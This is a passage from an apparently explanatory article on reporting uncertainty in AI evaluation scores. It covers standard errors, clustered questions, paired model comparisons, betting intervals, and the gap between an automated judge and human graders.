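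None of these intervals accounts for errors by the judge. In a check on ten answers, the judge's scores averaged 6.4 points higher than those of three human graders. This difference is larger than the half-width of every partial-credit interval based on 615 questions.

### Reporting the result

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and the standard error with every average and, where questions share a source, the number of clusters. For comparisons between two models, Miller also recommends giving the paired difference, its interval and the correlation between the models' scores. Readers can then recompute the interval under a different bound.

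The framework that Mitra describes offers bootstrap intervals, Student's t intervals for averages and Wilson intervals for proportions. None of these guarantees its coverage for fractional scores, so many evaluators will have to calculate a guaranteed interval separately.

For the 400 rubric scores, a complete report could read: "The average score was 0.70, with a 95% betting interval from 0.67 to 0.73. We drew 400 questions independently from our question bank and ran the model once on each. Scores could range from 0 to 1. We chose the number of questions and the betting method before grading. The interval covers random variation in the questions and answers, but not grader errors."
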